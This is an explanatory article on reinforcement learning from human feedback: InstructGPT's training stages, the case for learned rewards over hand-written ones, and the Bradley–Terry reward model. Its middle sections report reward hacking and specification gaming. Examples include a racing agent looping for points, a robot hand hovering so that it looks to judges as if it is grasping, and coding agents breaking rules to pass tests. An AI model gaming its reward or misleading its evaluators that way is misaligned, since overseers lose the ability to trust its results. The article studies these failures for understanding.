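# Why Language Models Are Trained on Human Preferences, and Whether They Keep Their Earlier Abilities

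## How a language model is trained, and where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people prefer. People compare several of the model's outputs, a second neural network learns from those comparisons to score any output, and the model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. By this stage, a language model has already trained on a large part of the public web and can do many things, so RLHF has to change how the model behaves without damaging those abilities.

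### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The Atari game Pong is about the simplest case. Each side has a paddle and scores a point by getting the ball past the other. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks at DeepMind on Pong and six other games. A network received the pixels on the screen, a list of the moves it could make, and the change in the game score after each move. A move is called an action, and the change in score is called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability for a given screen, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward.

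At the start the network's weights are random, so the paddle moves aimlessly. One simple way to improve its play is to adjust the weights after each point. If the network won the point, the training program makes every move it played in that rally slightly more probable, and if it lost, slightly less probable. This is crude, because a good return early in a lost rally becomes less probable along with the blunder that ended it. Over thousands of rallies, though, good moves appear more often in points won than in points lost, so they become more probable overall. Methods that work this way are called policy gradients. Mnih and colleagues used a different algorithm, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, but it learned from the same score. Their system beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

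The game's programmers had decided decades earlier what counted as good play, so DeepMind did not have to. The emulator, the software that runs the old game on a modern computer, outputs the score at every step. An environment reward is one that, like this score, comes from the task itself or from a hand-written program.

### Why a base model does not follow instructions

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. This step is repeated an enormous number of times. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming all help with the prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. No person grades its work,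 because the text already contains the right answer. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This already makes it a policy in the same sense as in Pong, with the text so far in place of the screen and each new token as an action, often chosen from more than 50,000 possible tokens (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

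A base model can respond to a request by continuing the text instead of doing what was asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but they did not choose among the outputs. Fortune (2022) reported that a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old could likewise lead GPT-3 to write more phrases like it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a pattern, as though the prompt were text on some random webpage. A request for a story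 on a webpage may well be part of a list of such requests, in which case the most likely continuation is the next request.

Later and larger base models behave in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, went on to name the governor of Florida that year, and then drifted into executive orders and amendments to a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

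The base model plainly had the fact, and in general the main difficulty with base models is getting them to use the abilities they have. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short piece of code was for, the output they published was a set of four multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question correctly about half the time. It also did markedly better when the prompt began with text that set up a question-and-answer pattern. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the next token on a page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions and only sometimes leads to the same text.

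### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in January 2022, is GPT-3 after three further stages of training. It is now a historical system, but Lambert still treats the three stages as the canonical form of RLHF. OpenAI wrote that it trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

For the human part of the work, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a public test page for earlier versions of the model. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Others were questions, requests for ideas, or requests to summarise or rewrite a text. More than 96% were in English.

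Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The contractors wrote good responses to 12,725 prompts, and GPT-3 was then trained to predict the next token in those responses. The contractors also had to write 11,295 of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. After SFT, the model answers a request where the base model would have continued its text. But SFT works by imitation, so each example gives the model a response to copy without showing which other responses would have been better or worse.

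In the next stage, contractors supplied that information by ranking responses from models that had been through earlier training. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. When a user had asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness to that user first. It reversed this priority when it evaluated the finished models.

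Records of this kind are called preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model that had been through SFT. They removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the rest to give a higher score to the response a contractor preferred than to the one the contractor ranked below it. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), even when the policy it scored had 175 billion, because training a larger reward model could be unstable and the smaller one used much less computation.

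The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes a response to each prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. PPO makes responses more probable if they score better than expected and less probable if they score worse, and it limits how far any one update can move the policy. The researchers also kept a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference and reduced the policy's reward when it drifted from that copy. They measured drift with the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability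 distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

OpenAI could repeat the last two stages by collecting new rankings of the improved policy's responses, training a new reward model, and running reinforcement learning again. In practice, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of outputs from SFT models, and only some were of outputs from policies already trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned mostly from SFT outputs, although it later had to score responses from policies being trained with PPO.

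### An environment without a score

Unlike Pong, this last stage of training has no built-in score. The Pong emulator moves the ball in response to the paddle, draws the next screen and counts the points. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own set-up as a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, where a player pulls the lever once and the round is over. The environment presents a customer's prompt, accepts one response and ends the episode. There is no next screen, and nothing in the environment measures whether a requested story about a frog is good, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

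In InstructGPT, the reward came from a reward model trained on output rankings by about 40 people, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim that it captured human values in general.

Lambert also contrasts RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the designer of the learning system cannot change. In RLHF the designer builds the reward. This gives the designer much more control over the result, but it makes the system more complicated, and the reward only approximates what people want. The reward is also coarse, because a whole response, which may be several hundred tokens long, gets a single number, much as a whole rally in Pong gets a single point.

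The method worked on the measure OpenAI cared about most, which was human preference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

This training took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. SFT of the largest model used 4.9, and its reinforcement learning used 60. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), inferred that RLHF could teach GPT-3 only a limited amount that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. It suggested thinking of RLHF as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard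 to reach by prompting.

Lambert argues for a similar view, which he calls elicitation, but he expects it to hold only when the training after pretraining is fairly light. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing used to train leading models, and at that scale it is harder to argue that training only brings out abilities the model already had. That still seems right for InstructGPT, which makes the base model's abilities the most valuable part of the project.

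RLHF is now only one part of post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into SFT, preference tuning against a learned judge (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the output.

### Two questions

The case for RLHF depends on there being tasks whose outputs no program can check, and on people judging those outputs well enough for a network to learn from their judgments. Learning a reward from people is harder to justify when a program can check the outputs, because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, people disagree with one another, and the reward model only approximates their judgments.

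Training a language model on human preferences can also weaken abilities it already has. A network that learns Pong from random weights has no earlier abilities to lose, but InstructGPT started from GPT-3, and each update that raised the reward model's score changed the same weights that held what GPT-3 had learned from text. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, OpenAI's models did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, a loss the company called an "alignment tax".

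## The argument for learning the reward from people

Given what training on human preferences can cost, there should be a good reason not to write the reward by hand. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. For many tasks, nobody can write a program that scores success.
2. If the developer writes a program that scores something close to success, training tends to exploit the difference.
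3. People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce or define themselves.
4. People are too slow to judge every attempt a model makes in training, so a second model has to learn their judgments.

If all four hold, the developer should train a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made most of this argument in the introduction to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), before anyone had applied the method to a large language model.

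### Tasks without a score

A program can check whether a chess position is checkmate by applying the rules of the game, but there are no such rules for checking whether a summary is good. A good summary is accurate, reads well and keeps the important points, which depend on the text and the reader. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the more general point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that tasks such as answering emails or running a business, unlike games, do not come with a reward function. The objective exists only in the user's intentions, and the user may never have spelled it out.

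Researchers had an automatic score for summaries, called ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human-written summary of the same text. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for a network that summarised news articles. The network scored 39.1 on ROUGE-L, compared with 35.5 for a version that had only imitated human summaries. But when people rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, its average readability was 4.18, compared with 6.76 for the imitation model, and its average relevance was 6.32, compared with 7.14. Its summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42 for the imitation model's, although it ended in fragments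 such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races."

ROUGE was somewhat useful as a reward. When Paulus and his co-authors combined it with imitation, people rated the summaries higher than those from either method alone. But it is a rough measure, and it seems to get rougher as models improve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with the choices of OpenAI's contractors. ROUGE matched the contractors' choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

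### What a hand-written reward leaves out

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

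The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked properly. Human players know that the aim of a race is to finish, so a scoring rule that leaves this out does little harm when they play, but the agent had only the points to learn from.

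*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that meets an objective as written without achieving what its designer intended. When the objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking. Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

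The designer of the Lego task could improve the rule by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But it is easy to miss a condition, even in a task with only two blocks. A designer who wanted a good story about a frog in ancient Greece would not know which conditions to start with.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that such failures have general causes, not just careless design. One cause is that the reward can only depend on what the system observes. If a cleaning robot loses reward for every mess it sees, it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An office cleaner who uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using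 bleach could pour it down the drain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms make this worse, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

The problem persists in more capable systems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews a decade of cases, up to language models that write code. One benchmark it covers, ImpossibleBench, gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent must break a rule to pass every test.

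Still, the premise describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. OpenAI noted that imperfect measures often work well, and in Pong, scoring points is nearly the same as playing well. Unexpected solutions can also be good. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and her co-authors place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of surprising solutions, and say there is no objective way to separate the good from the bad. A person can only tell them apart by knowing what somebody wanted.

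### Recognising good work without being able to do it

People can convey what they want by demonstrating it. In imitation learning, such as SFT, a model copies what a person does. Inverse reinforcement learning, described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), infers a reward function that a person's behavior would maximise. A developer can then train a policy on that reward. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) gives the example of driving. A hand-written reward would need a list of everything a good driver does, with a weight for each item, including exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates these weights from records of people driving.

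The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Suppose a task has a finite number of states, and the expert takes action 1 in all of them. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each state onwards. The inequality means the expert cannot expect to do better by switching to another action for one step. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it, and doubling all the values of a reward function that satisfies it gives another that does. Ng and Russell narrowed the choice with rules of thumb, such as preferring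 small rewards and a wide margin between the expert's action and the next best.

This ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to match the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm gets close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. But this approach needs an expert who can demonstrate the task. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, whose movements no person can easily demonstrate. People can still see whether such a robot is doing what they wanted.

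Leike and colleagues had further objections to demonstrations. Even a perfect imitator performs no better than the person it imitates, and demonstrating a task takes an expert, whereas a non-expert can often judge the result. Demonstrating is also an inefficient way to communicate what one wants. Asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days so that a machine can infer the preference.

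The case against demonstrations is weaker for language models, since people can write summaries and answer questions. But Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that imitation still treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Contractors preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only imitated the posters. However, the posters were not professional writers, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result shows that feedback can make a model better than the examples it started from, but not that feedback beats good examples at the same cost.

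Leike and his co-authors stated the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving one. Judging is again easier if the user also asks for an explanation. For support they cited complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. With known methods, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The example is slightly awkward because a program can do the checking, so no human judge is needed. For stories and advice, the assumption rests more on everyday experience, since many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one.

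### Too many attempts to judge

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts. Christiano and his co-authors considered systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and thought it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person supply the reward throughout. A year earlier, Amodei and colleagues had called this difficulty the problem of scalable oversight. The ideal reward for a cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting after every training attempt. One of their suggestions was to train a model to predict the reward from a limited number of real evaluations, and use its predictions for the other attempts.

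A reward model reduces the amount of feedback people have to give. In the experiments of Christiano and his co-authors, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In some earlier methods, a person rewarded individual actions and so had to know which ones mattered. With a reward model, the person judges the outcome, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions led to it.

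Christiano and his co-authors set four requirements for a method. It should work on tasks where people can recognise the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, allow non-experts to teach it, scale to large problems, and need little human feedback. Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, which need demonstrations, do not meet the first requirement, and having a person score every attempt takes far too much feedback. RLHF can meet all four, though the requirement about non-experts is harder to meet with language models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise.

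### A learned reward is also a stand-in

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can exploit it much as the boat exploited the CoastRunners score. Before RLHF had its present form, Amodei and his co-authors warned that inputs designed to fool a neural network could also fool a learned reward, and that such a reward might contain regions with absurdly high values. Leike and his co-authors called this problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and researchers have since measured it in language models.

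The usual reply is that a learned reward is easier to correct. To fix a hand-written rule, the designer has to notice the fault, work out its cause and write a new rule. With a reward model, people only have to see the bad outputs and mark them as worse. This works only if they keep giving feedback while the policy trains. When Christiano and his co-authors collected feedback only at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies became endless.

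Some direct evidence also favours the learned reward. Stiennon and his co-authors found that optimising too hard for either ROUGE or their reward model eventually made summaries worse, but with ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) mostly criticise the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they too accept that it can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written rewards. This is enough for the argument, which requires only that the learned reward be better than the alternative.

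### Errors the judges cannot see

People can correct only the mistakes they notice. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, but they saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

People can miss errors even when they have all the information they need. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. In another study they cite, people overlooked security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into code. RLHF can make this worse, because the reward model learns what people approve of, and people may approve of a wrong answer if it sounds confident. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF can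 fully solve it.

Leike and his co-authors proposed using assistant models to help people judge harder work. Nobody can read a whole fantasy novel for every training attempt, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. People would train these assistants with reward models too, on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. The researchers left open whether the assistants' small errors would add up to large ones, and said that success was not guaranteed.

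This objection is more serious than the one about stand-ins. More feedback can correct a reward model that predicts its judges' preferences wrongly, but it does not help when most of the judges make the same mistake. The argument therefore holds only for tasks that people can judge well, given whatever help they have.

### Preferences, values and interests

Even a careful judge may prefer something that is not good for the user. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Their contractors could not see the context in which a prompt or response would appear, so they often had to guess what would suit the user.

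Some critics object to building alignment on preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as the basis of human values, of how we learn about those values, or of what an AI system ought to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the approach: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe.

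A developer can use comparisons without accepting any of this. The contractors who compared summaries for Stiennon and his co-authors had detailed instructions to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Their comparisons are therefore evidence about quality by a stated standard, not only about what they liked, and such a standard can include accuracy or the user's long-term interests. This reply is weaker for an open-ended chatbot, because people disagree much more about what a good answer to a personal or political question is than about what a faithful summary is.

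### Whose preferences?

Leike and his co-authors set aside the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow. They considered their method neutral on it, since anyone could supply the feedback. A company that trains a model for the public has to choose someone, and Ouyang and his co-authors were unusually frank about whom OpenAI had chosen. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For most of the project, the customers whose prompts OpenAI used came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees.

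The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had just one of them label most comparisons. Standard reward modelling treats such disagreement as noise. According to Casper and his co-authors, the majority therefore wins when preferences really differ, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. The contractors were still not necessarily representative of the public, and OpenAI's researchers did not claim that they, their contractors or their customers were the right source of preferences. They thought no single system could be trained to suit everyone, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

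The argument for learning a reward from people does not settle which people to learn from. A hand-written reward also depends on someone's judgment, since its programmer decides what counts as good. If anything, RLHF makes the choice of whose judgment to use easier to examine, because people can read the instructions and count the contractors.

### Comparisons are one method among several

The argument supports two conclusions to different degrees. If the goal exists only in people's intentions and hand-written substitutes for it fail, it follows fairly directly that people have to define the goal when no program can. The argument gives less support to the conclusion that people should define it by comparing pairs of outputs, because none of the four premises is about pairs.

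The case for comparisons is practical. Christiano and his co-authors found that people were much more consistent when they compared two clips than when they scored each clip. The drawback is that a comparison does not record how much better one option is. Casper and his co-authors give an example with two kinds of action. People always recognise that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but they notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a system that learns from them will favour A, even though B's average rating is 4.

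Scores would preserve that difference, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently. People can also correct an output, which takes more effort and skill, or comment on it in writing, which conveys a lot of information that is hard to turn into a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes successful training of language models on feedback from another AI model, known as RLAIF. People then no longer make each comparison, but a developer still has to choose the judging model and decide what it should prefer.

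## Turning comparisons into a reward

A comparison records which of two responses a person preferred. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, including responses that nobody has compared. The standard way to get these numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s, and it can also rank sports teams from match results or wines from paired tastings.

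### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose every response has a positive strength, s, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose A three times out of four. It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, r, which can be any number, positive or negative. Substituting s = exp(r) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

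P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This r is the reward. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

The model's main assumption is that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. This rule lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made, but real preferences need not follow it. If three judges rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three the same reward.

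### Fitting the rewards

The reward model computes r for each response, and training adjusts its weights until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred response wins) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred))

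The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a set of independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. Minimising the total loss therefore finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

| Reward gap (A minus B) | Predicted chance that a person prefers A | Loss if the person prefers A | Loss if the person prefers B |
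|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step pushes the preferred response's reward up and the rejected one's down, with a strength proportional to the probability the model had given to the rejected response being better. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a reward gap of 3 has little effect, while a pair it ranks wrongly by the same gap has about 20 times as much effect.

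If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If all 100 choose A, a larger gap always gives a lower loss, so the gap can grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, which keeps the rewards within bounds. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and reduces the effect of a mistaken label, which on a pair with a gap of 6 adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 6.

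For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time, so a single response could appear in eight comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model trained on the same responses so often that it overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. OpenAI solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step, which also saved computation because the network processed each response only once.

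### Only differences count

Adding 10 to every reward does not change the difference between any two rewards, because (r_A + 10) − (r_B + 10) = r_A − r_B. The predictions and the loss also stay the same, so comparison data cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Developers choose that level by convention, so a reward of 0 does not mean that a response is neutral or acceptable. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the contractors' own written responses scored 0 on average, and Christiano's team rescaled its rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread.

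Comparisons determine the reward even less fully for language models, because people compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to only one prompt leaves the gaps between compared responses unchanged. So if a poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 2, the poem is not necessarily better of its kind. This does no harm in principle, since the policy chooses its response but not the prompt.

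Doubling the rewards, however, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and a predicted 73% into 88%, so the data do determine the scale. But the scale measures how reliably people choose one response over another, which can differ from how much the choice matters. In the example from Casper and his co-authors, where action A won 60% of comparisons although B was worth ten times as much, the fitted reward for A would be about 0.4 higher than the reward for B.

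### The limit set by disagreement

The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, 72.6% to be exact, puts a limit on how well any reward model can predict their choices. Suppose that every pair is equally hard, and that each contractor independently picks the response most contractors would prefer with probability p. Two contractors agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

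The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.84. A perfect reward model, which always gave the higher score to the response most contractors would prefer, would therefore match a single contractor's label about 84% of the time.

To test its reward models, OpenAI divided the contractors into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the groups they had trained on, and 69.6% in the group left out. The 72.4% is almost exactly how often a second contractor would have agreed with the choice. A reward model can in principle predict choices better than any one contractor, because the second contractor also makes random slips and the model learns from thousands of comparisons by many people.

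However, the 84% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is the most favourable assumption possible. At the other extreme, everyone would agree on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Contractors would still agree 72.6% of the time, but no model could match more than 72.6% of the labels, and OpenAI's model would already have been about as good as possible. The true ceiling is somewhere between 73% and 84%. Having many people label the same pairs would help to locate it, but OpenAI mostly paid for one label per comparison.

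The ceiling applies to matching individual labels, so a reward model can be better at predicting what most contractors prefer than its measured accuracy suggests. Random labeling mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, so a model can learn the majority preference even if 16% of its training labels contradict it, though it needs more data to do so. Mistakes that most contractors share do not lower the agreement rate, so we cannot use that rate to detect them.

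### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Before 2017, the closest methods either learned rewards from comparisons only on small problems or assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. Christiano's team replaced that sum with a neural network and tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent could not see the true reward, and the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that showed the game score.

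Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the environment and trained on the predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called a tie, or chose "can't tell". The reward model trained on all the answers except "can't tell", counting a tie as half a win for each clip. It predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the formula above used each clip's total. To save human time, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the data and mostly asked about pairs on which the three models' predictions differed. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

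Most of the people who made the comparisons were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a sentence or two of instructions before judging a robot, and played a game for five minutes before judging it. They took three to five seconds on the average comparison.

On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also tried labels from a program that used the true reward to give the right answer every time. Human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this guided learning better than the hand-written bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

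With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned substantially in most Atari games but often did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the real score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the game score. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent driving at random almost never manages, while the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. Each of these human results comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

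The researchers then trained behaviors that had no existing reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips and land upright each time. With 800, they taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach an agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave this feedback themselves rather than collecting it from ordinary users.

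The endless rallies in Pong came from a test with feedback only at the start. A program supplied the labels, so human error cannot explain the failure. As the policy improved, it reached situations that did not appear in the early clips, and a reward model trained only on those clips had captured only part of the true reward. In the main Atari experiments, the researchers collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and spread the rest over training. They collected comparisons more slowly as training went on, and trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

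### Why comparisons worked better than scores

Scores were harder than comparisons for people to give consistently, but human inconsistency wasn't the only problem with them. In another test, the researchers trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, even though an exact score contains more information. The likely cause is that the rewards varied a lot in size, which makes them hard for a network to predict, while comparisons only require it to get the order right.

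Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had reduced every game reward to its sign, so the rewards no longer varied in size. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when the scale of quality is unknown or uneven, as it usually is for text, which has no natural unit of quality.

Showing clips also reduced the number of comparisons needed. The researchers would have needed many more with single frames to get the same result, because people need some context before they can judge what is happening. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out the situation.

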